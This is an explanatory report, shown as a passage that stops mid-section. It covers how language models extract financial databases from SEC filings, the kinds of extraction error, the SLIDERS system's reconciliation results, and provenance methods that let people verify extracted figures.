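# Human verification of financial databases extracted by language models

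## Financial filings, databases and the errors that matter

Human verification of a financial database means comparing its figures with the company reports they came from and correcting those that do not match. Firms have sold such databases since the 1960s, and for most of that time employees filled them by copying numbers from the reports. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write text in response to instructions, can now do this for thousands of reports at a time. They get some figures wrong, and these errors are hard to notice because they look like any other figure in the table.

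### What companies file and who copies it

Publicly traded companies in the United States report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. A company's annual report, filed on Form 10-K, describes the business and its risks and includes management's discussion of the year's results. The financial statements come next: the balance sheet (what the company owns and owes on one day), the income statement and the cash flow statement. The notes to the statements are often longer than the statements themselves and give details such as which loans make up the debt and when each is due. The exhibits at the end include important contracts, such as loan agreements.

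Three times a year the company also files a shorter quarterly report, the 10-Q, with unaudited statements. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file semiannual reports instead, with quarterly reporting as the default (Morgan Lewis, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers*, 2026). The plan was still a proposal in late November.

The best-known database compiled from these filings is Compustat, which S&P Global sells. Its annual file has about 900 items. *Lost in Standardization* (Du, Huddart and Jiang, 2021) cites S&P's technical staff as saying that employees read the filings and assemble the items following a private manual. Investment professionals trade on the data, and scholars depend on it heavily. *Data Quality Problems Troubling Business and Financial Researchers* (Liu, 2020) estimates that more than six thousand articles from 2019 alone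 mention Compustat.

Copying financial data by hand is slow and leaves gaps. Du and colleagues cite a 2010 estimate that the median filing took 15 weekdays to reach Compustat. In *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis*, Nair and Shraga (2026) cite an estimate that missing data affect more than 70% of firms. Analysts who drop firms with incomplete data skew their samples towards large companies.

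### Why machine-readable tags do not fill the holes

Since 2009 the SEC has required companies to label the figures in their financial statements with machine-readable tags, in a format called XBRL. The largest companies started that June and the last group two years later. Inline XBRL, which the SEC adopted in 2018, puts the tags inside the same document that people read. A program can use the tags to find "inventory" or "total assets" without interpreting any English. Where a tag exists, the program can also compare an extracted value with the tagged one.

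Some of the gaps come from the tagging rules. Williams (2015), in *The Prediction Of Future Earnings Using Financial Statement Information*, gives the example of a balance sheet that lists current liabilities of $125,000 and long-term debt of $75,000 but prints no total. Because the tags must mirror the printed page, the filing has no tag for total liabilities that a program could find. Williams tried to collect 70 accounting concepts from early XBRL filings, but too many were missing to build the intended forecasting model. Du and colleagues filled this sort of gap by adding up lower-level tags according to the official hierarchy.

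Arithmetic does not help when a fact was never tagged as a number. Some tags in the notes label a whole passage by topic, which helps to find the passage but does not separate out the terms inside it. Companies also create custom tags that other companies may not use. The tagging mandate centres on the financial statements, so most figures in management's discussion and in loan contracts filed as exhibits have no tags. Filings from before 2009 have none either, and a company that reports only to a regulator abroad may face no tagging rule. A program that can work with ordinary prose can help in these cases.

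### One figure, from page to query

An invented company, Halden Tools, has a debt note in its 10-K for 2025 with a table headed "in millions". The line for the revolving credit facility, a loan that the company can draw on and repay as it likes up to a limit, shows 412.5 in the 2025 column and 380.0 in the 2024 column. A sentence under the table gives the limit as $1.0 billion.

Someone building a database of company borrowing first writes a schema, which lists the tables and fields to fill and gives the type, unit and scale of each field. Here the schema might have one table, "borrowings", with fields for the company, the balance date, the kind of loan, the amount outstanding in dollars and the interest rate. The language model receives the schema and the text of the note and returns a record, which is one row of the table: Halden Tools, 31 December 2025, revolver, 412,500,000, and an empty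 field for the rate, since the filing does not give one. Systems such as SLIDERS do this across many long documents.

People then question the database in SQL, the standard language for querying tables. To find out how much all the companies had drawn on their revolvers at the end of 2025, an analyst would run:

```
SELECT SUM(amount_outstanding) FROM borrowings
WHERE loan_type = 'revolver' AND balance_date = '2025-12-31';
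```

A second language model can write the SQL from a question in plain English. Either way, the answer is a single number that doesn't show whether the Halden record was correct.

### The kinds of error

The same note can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Error | What the database holds |
|---|---|
| Wrong scale | An amount of $412.50, because the model ignored the heading "in millions" |
| Wrong period or column | $380.0 million, the 2024 balance, under the 2025 date |
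| Wrong definition | $1.0 billion, the limit, as the amount outstanding |
| Invented value | An interest rate of 6.2%, which appears nowhere in the filing |
| Duplicate | Two records of the same loan, one from the note and one from management's discussion, so that a sum counts $825.0 million |
| Omission | No record of a $15 million loan to a subsidiary, which the company mentions in one sentence of the note |

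Somebody will probably notice a revolving credit facility recorded as $412.50, because the amount is absurdly small. A 2024 balance recorded for the wrong year is harder to catch, because it is a real figure from the right line of the right page.

Definitions cause the most trouble, because the correct answer depends on what whoever wrote the schema meant. Nair and Shraga labelled 347 passages from 10-Ks by hand and needed rules for each item. Research spending, for example, excludes forecasts, percentages of sales and one-time charges for research that came with an acquisition. A statement that no commercial paper is outstanding counts as a debt of zero, not a missing value. Nair and Shraga still describe the target for credit facilities as borrowing amounts in one place and borrowing capacities in another. For Halden Tools, the first is $412.5 million and the second is $1.0 billion.

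### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how good an extraction is. Precision is the share of stored records that are right. Recall is the share of the true facts that made it into the database. Suppose a filing contains ten facts about debt, and the database has eight records from it, of which six are right. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two into one score, F1, the harmonic mean:

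F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to about 67% here. An invented value or a duplicate lowers precision only, and an omission lowers recall only. A figure from the wrong column lowers both, because the wrong record is there and the right one is not.

Raising precision can lower recall. When Nair and Shraga gave Llama-3 8B, a small open model from 2024, extra instructions about what to leave out of short-term debt, its precision rose from 44% to 52% and its recall fell from 37% to 23%. Current models are far better, so these percentages mean little today, but the tradeoff is general. A system that stores only the values that seem safe will look accurate to a reviewer who checks only those values, because that check doesn't catch omissions.

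The scores also depend on what counts as a match. Nair and Shraga accepted a record only if the year, the amount and a flag for group-wide figures were all exactly right. Checking the amount alone would give higher scores for the same output.

### How accurate the hand-built databases are

A language model does not have to be perfect to be as good as the process it replaces. Several studies have compared Compustat with the filings it draws on, but they measure differences, not all of which are mistakes.

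In an early example from Liu's review, San Miguel (1977) compared Compustat's 1972 research spending figures for 256 firms with their 10-Ks and found that 78, about 30%, differed. Most of the differences arose because Compustat used a wrong definition across companies, counting research that firms carried out under contract.

Tagged filings later made larger comparisons possible. Boritz and No (2013), also in Liu's review, compared about 14,000 tagged facts from 150 filings from 2009 to 2011 with Compustat. Compustat matched 44.3% of them, differed on 4.8% and lacked 50.9%, so about 90% of the facts it did hold matched. Compustat collects only a fixed set of items, so a missing fact isn't necessarily an error. Chychyla and Kogan (2015) compared 30 items for about 5,000 companies and found significant differences in 17. Simple items such as total assets matched better than complicated ones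 such as cost of goods sold.

Much of the difference between Compustat's figures and companies' filings is due to policy, because Compustat adjusts what companies report to make their figures comparable. Bostwick, Lambert and Donelan (2016), in *A wrench in the COGS*, found that Compustat's cost of goods sold was on average 7.5% below the companies' own figures for 2008 to 2011, and its gross margin 14.3% above. A gap that large and consistent in direction suggests a rule rather than data-entry errors. According to the data service WRDS, restated quarterly income statements also overwrite the original ones in Compustat's North American product, so a stored value can differ from the first filing and still be correct.

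Liu reports an estimate by Bratten and colleagues (2016) that 13% of Compustat's entries from footnotes were wrong. This is the closest figure to a true error rate. Kinney and Swanson (1993) had found that, for tax items, errors were generally more common in figures from footnotes than in those from the main statements. Language models should be compared with the 13% estimate, since people most want to use them on footnotes.

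Small differences in data can matter a lot when someone ranks companies. Du and colleagues compared accruals, roughly the part of profit that has not arrived as cash, in Compustat and in tagged filings for 19,615 company-years between 2012 and 2018. The average gap was half a percent of total assets, but when they sorted stocks into five groups by accruals, about 32% landed in a different group depending on the source. A strategy of buying the lowest group and betting against the highest earned 0.67% a month using the filings' data, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.30% using Compustat's.

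The most recent data in these comparisons are from 2018, and the footnote estimate is a decade old, so the current accuracy of human-compiled databases is uncertain.

### The 2025 study and its 95%

In *Structuring the Unstructured*, Choi, Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2025) report approximately 95% accuracy for a system built on language models, which they describe as typical of human annotators. The system is "multi-agent", meaning that it divides the work between model-driven components, one that extracts records and one that turns questions into SQL. The extraction component finds candidate figures and the nearby words that give the period or mark a forecast, then enters them in fields for metric, value, unit, period and qualifier. The system then uses fixed rules to settle units and fiscal periods, and targeted questions to check the values for consistency.

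For the test, trained financial analysts labelled 1,200 filings, including 10-Ks and earnings releases, for revenue, operating income, free cash flow and guidance (a company's own forecasts). An extracted value counted as correct if it agreed with the analysts' label. The 95% is rounded from 95.3% for "metric precision", which Choi and colleagues do not define further; judging by the name, it is the share of extracted metrics that were right. "Structuring accuracy" was lower, at 91.6%, even though every record complied with the schema, so compliance does not guarantee that a record is correct.

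Precision does not measure omissions. Choi and colleagues also report an F1 of 91.2%. If that comes from the same count as the 95.3% precision, recall was about 87%, which means about one fact in eight was missing. This inference is shaky because they also report 91.2% as the precision in another comparison.

The match with human annotators is untested because the study contains no human score. The analysts' labels were the answer key, so they were counted as correct by definition. Scoring the analysts would have required a second group to work separately and be marked against the first. The 95% figure also can't be compared directly with the 13% error rate for Compustat's footnotes, because revenue and operating income are among the easiest figures to find in a filing.

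The study is more informative about which errors occur. Without the fixed rules, 12.9% of values had unit errors and 15.4% had the wrong period; with them, the rates were 2.3% and 3.1%. In one case, an older model given only a bare instruction stored a forecast operating margin of 15–17% as an actual result of 16.0%, a number the company had never reported. Human evaluators rated 91% of the system's final answers to analysts' questions as correct, but Choi and colleagues do not separate the failures caused by bad records from those caused by bad SQL.

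## How a language model builds a database from filings

SLIDERS is a system that answers questions about long documents by first turning them into a database. *Contexts are Never Long Enough* (Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, 2026) described it in April 2026, and *SLIDERS*, a revision from late that year, added a count of errors. The researchers, who work at Stanford University, also published their prompts, the written instructions given to the models, so outsiders can follow a figure from the page to the answer.

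SLIDERS needs a database because the filings are too long for a model to read at once. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4.1, the 2025 OpenAI model used for most of the results below, has a context window of about a million tokens. In one of the Stanford tests, a hundred quarterly reports came to 36 million tokens.

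### Splitting the filing

SLIDERS cuts each filing into chunks, and a model reads each chunk on its own. A program first finds the headings, tables and captions so that no cut splits a table or paragraph. Each chunk keeps the document's title, a short description of the document and the headings it falls under. The debt table of Halden Tools, the invented company from the previous section, would be labeled something like "Halden Tools 10-K 2025, Notes to the Financial Statements, Debt".

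The label identifies whose debt a table shows, which a model can't determine from the table alone, but it doesn't include all the context the model needs. Some companies state once, near the front, that all amounts are in thousands. Others define a term such as "the Facility" on one page and use it forty pages later. The extraction prompt limits the model to the content of the current page, so it can miss a scale or definition given elsewhere in the filing.

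Reading in pieces also makes it hard to answer questions such as "Which company has the lowest long-term borrowing?" A model given a few pages of one filing can't compare companies, and it might record only the smallest loan on those pages. SLIDERS therefore rewrites the question for this step as a request for every relevant figure, and leaves the comparison until the end.

### Choosing the schema

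A model also writes the schema, using the question, descriptions of the documents and the text of a sample of them. The schema gives each field a type, a unit, a scale and a description of what belongs in it. Joshi and colleagues ask the model for more fields than the question needs, so that people can use the same table to answer later questions. For a question about long-term borrowing, the model might add the company's sector, the kind of debt and the stated reason for borrowing.

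The schema may lack a field if the sample does not represent all the documents. The database then omits that information, and a later question that needs it may fail because SLIDERS does not yet go back to the filings to fill in the missing field.

A vague field description does more harm than a missing field because the records still look complete. If the field for Halden's revolver is described only as "borrowing", either $412.5 million or $1.0 billion could fill it. The library of guidelines that SLIDERS consults gives the model little help with such choices, because it covers stories, policy papers and datasets but not financial filings.

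Joshi and colleagues had three models write the schema to test how much the choice matters. For each question, GPT-4.1 produced on average one table with 3.3 fields, and GPT-5 produced 1.54 tables with 13.3 fields. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about single company filings, accuracy was 76.7% with GPT-4.1's schemas and 80.0% with those of GPT-5 or the small model GPT-4.1-mini. The number of fields therefore made little difference. The test did not isolate the effect of a badly worded definition.

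### Testing for relevance and extracting

Most pages of a filing contain nothing about debt. Joshi and colleagues found that when a chunk did not mention a field, the model often invented a value for it. They suspect that training rewards models more for matching the required format than for leaving a field empty. SLIDERS therefore has a model first judge whether anything in the chunk could help to answer the question, and extracts data only from chunks that pass.

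Halden's $15 million subsidiary loan takes up one sentence, and it will be missing from the database if the model judges the chunk containing it irrelevant. To measure how often such errors happen, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 516 chunks behind 20 wrong answers. The relevance test had rejected 282 of them, one by mistake. They report a false-negative rate of 0.4%, which is consistent with the share of rejected chunks that should have passed. The share of useful chunks lost could be higher, because it depends on how many of the 234 chunks that passed were useful, which they do not report. They also warn in the revised paper that the sample is small and may not be representative.

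When a chunk passes, the model fills in the fields. For each one, SLIDERS stores three things together: the value, the quotation that supports it and a rationale, which explains how the model got from the quotation to the value. Halden's revolver would look like this:

| Part | Stored content |
|---|---|
| Value | 412,500,000 |
| Quotation | "Revolving credit facility 412.5 380.0" |
| Rationale | The 2025 column gives 412.5. The table heading says "in millions", so I multiplied by 1,000,000. |

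The model also marks whether the page states the value outright, and rates its confidence on a five-step scale from "Very Low" to "Very High". If it can't find a quotation, it must leave the value empty. That rule should stop most wholly invented values, such as the 6.2% interest rate in the previous section. It doesn't stop the model from taking a figure from the wrong column, because the quotation for that figure is real. The researchers checked 410 facts and found 99% correct.

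The three parts can contradict each other even when they are stored together. In the prompt's worked example, a page gives revenue of $1.23 billion and the schema asks for plain dollars. The rationale has the correct figure, 1230000000, but the value next to it is 1230, too small by a factor of a million, with a confidence of "Very High". The error appears in both versions of the paper. It's unclear whether any model copied it, but a reviewer who looked only at the value and the quotation could easily miss an error like this.

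### Reconciliation

Several chunks of one filing can mention the same loan, so the extracted table contains repeats and contradictions. In the test on a hundred quarterly reports, SLIDERS extracted 685 rows, while the answer key had 105. A model then reconciles the rows into a shorter table by writing SQL that inspects and changes them, using the quotations and rationales as evidence.

**Choosing a key.** The key is the set of fields that identifies what a row is about. Rows with the same key should describe the same fact and end up as one row. For loan balances, a sensible key is the company, the balance date and the kind of loan. The key must exclude the amount, because otherwise two rows with different amounts for the same balance would count as separate facts and both would be kept. SLIDERS prompts a model for the key three times and uses the majority answer.

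A key can be too broad or too narrow. If it consists of only the company and the date, Halden's revolver and its $15 million subsidiary loan have the same key, so the table has room for only one of them and the smaller loan may be left out. If it includes the exact wording of the loan's name, "revolver" and "revolving credit facility" are stored as two loans, and a sum counts the money twice.

**Matching names.** Company names also vary, so "Halden Tools", "Halden Tools, Inc." and "the Company" have to become one name before rows can share a key. SLIDERS first matches names within each document and then across documents. The model uses the other columns to help identify variants, then writes SQL that replaces them with one standard form. This step accounts for about 40% of the system's running cost because the model must search the whole table for possible matches.

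Matching errors can leave duplicate entries for one company or merge different companies. For example, a false match could merge Cantor Equity Partners V, one of the companies in the test, with a sister company whose name has a different numeral. The revised paper by Joshi and colleagues lists such false merges as a known weakness where many names are nearly the same.

**Grouping.** An SQL command then collects the rows that share a key, so the model compares only about five rows at a time. Comparing every pair of the 685 rows would take about 234,000 comparisons. If a row is put in the wrong group, however, the model never compares it with the rows it belongs with, so errors in the key or the names carry over into every later step.

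**Cleaning each group.** The model inspects a group and picks an operation, and it can repeat this up to five times. There are three main ones:

- *Removing duplicates.* If the note and management's discussion both give $412.5 million for Halden's revolver, the model keeps the row with the better evidence.
- *Resolving conflicts.* If one row says $412.5 million and another $1.0 billion, the model reads the quotations and rationales and keeps the value that fits the field's description best. This was the most common operation on financial filings.
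- *Merging partial records.* If one row has the amount of a loan and another has only its interest rate, the model copies the rate across. It does so only when the rows contain a single candidate for the empty field.

The prompt's goal is exactly one row per group. The model may keep several rows if it concludes that they describe different things, but when it is unsure, the default is to resolve the conflict and merge them.

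In a log from the paper, SLIDERS had eight rows for the manufacturer 3M at the end of 2022. Three gave results for the whole company, four gave results for its business segments and one came from a narrative summary. The model kept one row, from a table for the total company, with operating income of $6,539 million on sales of $34,229 million. That was the right choice for a question about 3M as a whole, but it left the table with no results for the health care segment.

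After each change, the model compares the table before and after to check whether the SQL did what the model intended. The prompt explicitly tells it not to judge whether the intention was right. The check therefore catches programming errors, but it passes a change in which the model picks the wrong figure and deletes the right one. If the SQL needs fixing, SLIDERS accepts the new version without a second check.

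### BioLargo's accounts payable

Joshi and colleagues illustrate reconciliation with a 2024 quarterly report from BioLargo, Inc. The question is how much the company has in accounts payable, the money it owes to suppliers. The schema has fields for the company, the period, the currency and the amount in thousands of dollars.

One chunk contains the balance sheet, which lists $1,740 thousand under "Accounts payable and accrued expenses". Accrued expenses are costs a company has run up but not yet paid, such as wages. Another chunk contains a note that splits the $1,740 thousand into $1,663 thousand of accounts payable and $77 thousand of accrued payroll. The note has a separate column for each of the company's units, and most of the payables, $1,357 thousand, belong to a unit called ONM.

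The model extracts 1,740 from the balance sheet and 1,663 from the note. Both rows have the same company and period, so they fall in the same group and conflict. Both numbers are in the filing, in the right period and at the right scale, so neither is a misreading. But the quotation for 1,740 includes the words "and accrued expenses", so that figure is broader than the field. SLIDERS therefore keeps 1,663 and returns $1,663,000.

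The human answer key had 1,740. Whoever wrote it probably took the first line that mentioned accounts payable. A third possible answer is $200 thousand, which the note lists in the column labeled "BIOLARGO, INC.", the name used in the question.

The system chose the correct value here, but its instructions don't guarantee that. The prompt for resolving conflicts tells the model to prefer values that match the field exactly, "not broader or narrower variants", which favours the note. It also tells the model to strongly prefer figures from the place where a company formally reports an item, and to rank main data sections above explanatory ones. Both of those instructions favour the balance sheet, so a model could follow the prompt and still choose 1,740.

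### Answering in SQL

Once the table is clean, a model turns the user's question into SQL. It receives the schema and some statistics, runs a query, checks the result and tries again if necessary. It then writes a final query that fetches the rows that support the answer, with their quotations, so that the answer can cite them.

The arithmetic is reliable because the database does it, but the query can still retrieve the wrong data. Joshi and colleagues found that confusing fiscal with calendar years was a common error.

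The prompt for this step includes a warning that stored values might be wrong, and it allows the model to drop rows with weak rationales and clean up values. This may correct some answers, but it creates a less obvious risk that a total can leave out rows that are still in the table, and that answers to two questions about the same data can use different rows. Someone who has checked the whole table would still have to look at the SQL.

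### The test on a hundred quarterly reports

To test the whole process, Joshi and colleagues built FinQ100 from the latest 10-Qs of 100 randomly chosen companies. It has 25 questions on long-term borrowing. They gave SLIDERS only one of these, "Which company has the lowest long-term borrowing?", when it built its database, and it then answered all 25 from the same table. Some answers are company names, such as the largest borrower (CarMax). Others depend on every record, such as the total across all companies (about $102.6 billion). Many companies without long-term debt don't state this in their filings, so the model has to infer the zero.

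| System | Accuracy on FinQ100 |
|---|---|
| SLIDERS with Qwen3.5 | 60.2% |
| SLIDERS with GPT-4.1 | 55.2% |
| SLIDERS with GPT-4.1, no reconciliation | 35.8% |
| Best competing method | 28.9% |

A language model graded the answers and gave partial credit for near misses. The best competing method, LongRAG, searches for long passages that resemble the question and passes them to GPT-4.1. Qwen3.5 is an open model from February 2026.

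Each of the 25 questions is worth four points. The gap between Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1 is little more than one question, which is too small to say which model is better. Reconciliation makes a difference of almost five questions, which is more convincing. The whole run with GPT-4.1 cost about $35.

The answer key may make the system look more accurate than it is, because the researchers started from a draft produced by automatic extraction. They then checked all the extracted values against the filings and reconciled the rows, both by hand, which should remove wrong values. But a loan that the extraction missed could also be missing from the key, unless someone noticed it while reading the filing.

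SLIDERS did far better on FinanceBench, scoring 89.3% on 150 questions (89.7% in the revised paper). GPT-4.1 scored 82% when it read the whole filing. Each FinanceBench question concerns one filing, so there are fewer names to match and fewer rows to reconcile, and an error about one company can't spoil an answer that covers a hundred. According to AllMind AI's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, accuracy also fell in Fin-RATE, a test of 17 models, by about 14% when questions compared companies and by about 19% when they followed one company over time.

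An accuracy of 89.3% on FinanceBench means that 16 answers were marked wrong, but some of these errors may be in the answer key. Joshi and colleagues used the stored quotations to check disagreements and found two questions where the key was incomplete because it was written as if the whole answer were on one page. They also had people regrade 50 of the system's answers. These graders accepted four that the grading model had marked wrong and rejected none that it had marked right.

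### Where the wrong values came from

The 55.2% score is for answers and doesn't show how many records were wrong. To check the records, Joshi and colleagues compared the final FinQ100 table from SLIDERS with their hand-made table, row by row. SLIDERS produced 90.1% of the rows in the hand-made table, but only 49% of the rows it produced matched a row there.

Those percentages and the 100 matched rows imply that the final table had about 204 rows, while the key had 111 (the April paper gave 105). The researchers attribute the extra rows to name matching, which left several rows for each of 16 companies. If those companies account for all the extra rows, each had six or seven too many. Adding up the amounts in this table would count some debts several times, even if every amount were correct.

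They then checked the amounts in the 100 matched rows:

| Outcome | Rows |
|---|---|
| Right value | 65 |
| Wrong value, though SLIDERS had extracted the right one | 15 |
| Wrong value, and SLIDERS had never extracted the right one | 20 |

When the right value had been extracted, reconciliation chose it in 65 of 80 cases, or 81%. Extraction caused more errors than reconciliation did. In 20 rows it skipped or misread the right figure, so reconciliation could not choose it. A reviewer correcting the database by hand could fix the 15 wrong choices by looking through the values that SLIDERS extracted and rejected, but would have to go back to the filing for the other 20.

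About a third of the matched records had the wrong amount. All of them fitted the schema and, under the quotation rule, should have come with real text from the filing.

The April paper concludes that SLIDERS is "not reliable enough for end-to-end automation", and the revised paper says 55% is not enough for full automation where the stakes are high. Both recommend that people check the extracted values, which the researchers expect to be much faster than starting from scratch. SLIDERS does not yet have a screen where reviewers can edit the schema or overrule a reconciliation decision.

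### Whether newer models change the conclusion

GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when the revised paper came out, and the researchers have not reported a FinQ100 run with a model newer than Qwen3.5. The closest evidence comes from other tests, such as Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, which measures how well models do the work of a junior analyst, who has to find the right source in company filings, apply the right accounting convention and carry exact numbers through several steps. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash led in mid-2026 with 57.9%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%, according to LLM Stats.

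Scores are higher on an older test of corporate finance questions. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on Vals AI's *CorpFin leaderboard* with 73.2%. The top twelve models are within about five points of each other, although some cost over thirty times as much as others per input token, so choosing a more expensive one adds little accuracy on this test.

Other results show faster progress. AllMind AI recounts that GPT-4 Turbo with a search tool failed 81% of 150 FinanceBench questions in 2023. SLIDERS now gets about nine in ten of them right. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the financial software company Hebbia, reports that Claude Fable 5 improved accuracy on financial documents by about 20% in relative terms, the largest gain that Hebbia's researcher had seen from a new model. The match between answers and citations stayed about the same. Anthropic has an interest in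 reporting gains, which makes the lack of improvement in citations more credible.

None of these tests involved building a database, and a score of 58% on analysts' questions does not mean that 42% of extracted figures would be wrong. A current model would probably do better than 55.2% on FinQ100, perhaps much better. That test used a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1-mini, to do the reading, and missing or misread figures were the biggest source of wrong amounts. Models newer than those on the leaderboards are also available now. But dropping human checks would require evidence that a system gets nearly all such records right without help, and the published scores on company filings are far below that level. A database built today would probably contain fewer errors than the Stanford group found, but people would still need to check it.

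## What provenance records, and when it can be relied on

A person checking an extracted figure has to find it in the filing. Provenance is the record of where a value came from and what happened to it afterwards. It may only name the filing, or it may point to a specific number on a specific line and list every change since. More detail makes errors easier to find, but a value with complete provenance can still be wrong.

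### From the document to the log of changes

At the coarsest level, provenance identifies the source document. A company name and year are not enough to do this because companies amend their filings, so the database should store the accession number that the SEC gives each submission. New versions can also make old links obsolete. *SARA* (2026) describes a system for auditors of sustainability reports, whose clients typically submit three to six versions. The system compares each version with the previous one and marks a match for rechecking if the matched passage has changed or disappeared.

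A page number narrows the search, but the same figure can appear several times on a page. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) used a program to look up 18 printed values in the 2024 annual reports of HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered. All 18 were on the expected pages, but eight occurred more than once.

Citing the exact words is much harder for current systems than citing the page. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of document extraction, gives credit only if the value and its citation are both correct. The best system, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, had an F1 of 84.9% for pages and 46.4% for words. Extend Max Context had a page F1 of 61.7% on short documents and zero on long ones.

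A reviewer can use a quotation to find the line in the source, and its character position to tell which occurrence the model used if the line appears more than once. The model has to copy the text rather than paraphrase it, as the sample prompt in Google's *Introducing LangExtract* instructs, so that software can find the words and store where they start and end. Positions are counted from the start of the converted text file, and converting the PDF again with other software can shift them all, so the database should keep the converted text too.

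A table row usually doesn't include its year or unit, so the column heading and units statement need separate quotations. In *Show Your Work* (2026), a test of ten small open models on SEC filings, most errors that passed a quotation check were misread units or columns on the correct line.

The last two levels concern the process rather than the page. One stores the versions of the model, prompt and schema, so that a reviewer can find every record a faulty prompt produced. The other logs merges and edits, showing who or what changed a value, when and why. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose an append-only log that reveals tampering and links technical changes to the people who approved them.

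For the revolver of Halden Tools, the invented company from the earlier sections, a complete entry might look like this:

| Part | Stored content |
|---|---|
| Document | Halden Tools, Inc., 10-K for 2025, with accession number and a copy of the converted text |
| Page and section | Page 74, Notes to the Financial Statements, Debt |
| Quotation | "Revolving credit facility 412.5 380.0" |
| Character position | Line starts at 288,114; "412.5" is at 288,140 to 288,144 |
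| Column heading | "December 31, 2025" |
| Units statement | "in millions", above the table |
| Value | Printed 412.5, stored 412,500,000 |
| Rationale | The 2025 column gives 412.5; multiplied by 1,000,000 because the table is in millions |
| Process | Model and version, prompt version 14, schema version 3, run on 2 March 2026 |
| Quotation check | Exact match, no alteration |
| Changes | 2 March: software merged a second record with the same amount, from page 41, and kept both quotations. 9 March: reviewer 7 changed the loan type from "line of credit" to "revolver" |

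Software can reliably fill in most of these parts by itself. The model supplies the quotation, the heading, the units statement and the rationale, and these need checking.

### Where-provenance and why-provenance

Database researchers had to explain query results long before language models existed. In 2001, Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan distinguished two kinds of provenance for query results. Where-provenance is the specific field and row from which a query copied a value. Why-provenance is the set of rows that produced the result. They defined why-provenance using witnesses. A witness is a group of rows from which the query would still return the same result, and it is minimal if removing any row would change that.

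Suppose the borrowings table has three rows for the end of 2025: Halden's revolver at $412.5 million, Halden's subsidiary loan at $15 million, and a $90 million revolver at another invented company, Corrin Mills. If an analyst asks for the balance of Halden's revolver, the where-provenance of the answer is the amount field in the first row. The why-provenance is the whole row, because its company, date and loan type matched the query's filter. A reviewer who checks only the amount could miss that the loan is not a revolver and should not be in the answer.

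The difference is larger for totals. The two revolvers add up to $502.5 million, but that number does not appear in any field, so it has no where-provenance. Its why-provenance is the two revolver rows, and verifying the total requires checking both against their filings. Neither kind of provenance covers a row that is missing from the table.

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) apply a similar idea to text. They call a passage verifiable provenance if the model gives the same answer from that passage as from the whole text, and they look for the smallest such passage. They report that asking a model for its source often produces an incorrect one. Their program, BLIP, instead runs the model on parts of the text to see which ones give the same answer. The passages it finds always reproduce the answer, and BLIP was over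 30% more accurate than the best alternative that returned passages of similar size.

For Halden's balance, this method has a clear advantage over a single quotation because the passage would have to include the words "in millions". Without them, a model shouldn't arrive at 412,500,000. But the method only guarantees how the model behaves, so the value can still misstate what is in the filing. If the model extracts the $1.0 billion limit as the balance, it will probably do so again when given that sentence alone, and the sentence will count as verifiable provenance for a wrong value.

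### The PROV standard

A value may go through several programs, and sometimes several organisations, before anyone queries it. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, gives them a common vocabulary for describing what happened to the value. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a filing or a record. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, such as an extraction run. An agent is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an activity.

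Named relations connect the records, extraction runs and source documents. `wasGeneratedBy` links the Halden record to the extraction run, `used` links the run to the 10-K, and `wasDerivedFrom` links the record to the 10-K. Other relations cover quoting (`wasQuotedFrom`) and revising (`wasRevisionOf`). When a reviewer corrects an amount, the corrected record can be a new entity that revises the old one, so the old value stays available.

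*OntExtract* (2025), a system for analysing documents, includes PROV's concepts in its database schema and stores a new version of the output after every processing step. This doesn't test whether the steps were right, so an extraction can be wrong even when its PROV documentation is perfect.

### Real quotations that do not support the value

*PAGR* (2026), a proposed framework for retrieval systems, distinguishes between a passage stating a fact and a model interpreting the passage as stating it. A person can check whether the passage states the fact by rereading it. An extracted record is evidence only of the model's interpretation, so the framework lets a model propose a fact but requires the fact to pass an independent check before it enters the database.

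A citation can exist without supporting the claim attached to it. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on money-laundering alerts, the best system scored 0.98 for valid citations and 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its explanations. The same gap can occur in financial data.

The quotation may be about the wrong thing. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinRank* that similar facts recur across sections, periods and comparable companies, so a numerically correct answer can rest on the wrong evidence. On a question in *NumTrace* (2026) about an investment group's shareholding, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, copied the figure of 256 shares exactly from the row for one member of the group. The number passed the test for values, but its provenance was wrong.

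The quotation may also support only part of the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined this with 14 models that answered medical questions from clinical guidelines. In 2,607 cases, a judging model found that the quotations only partly supported a claim. It then searched the sections that the answering model had read and copied out the missing support in 2,453 of those cases (94%). Software confirmed that the copied words were in the guidelines, but only the judging model assessed whether they filled the gap. If the same holds for filings, many incomplete citations need a second quotation, such as the units statement, rather than a different value.

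Another passage may also contradict the quotation. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) describes a system that labels the reports companies file about important events. A second step grades each label, but the grading model is given only the quotation, so it can't detect a quotation that seems correct by itself but conflicts with the rest of the filing. Such cases were rare among labels that scored at least 4 out of 5, of which 0.1% lacked support.

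### Quotations that the software has altered

Some pipelines edit the model's quotations before storing them. *From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) describes one for 10-Ks that first standardises typographic characters and trims each quotation to 60 words. If the result is not in the filing, the software keeps the longest matching clause of at least eight words. If there is none, it substitutes the most similar sentence or excerpt from a single paragraph, provided the word similarity is at least 0.65 out of 1.

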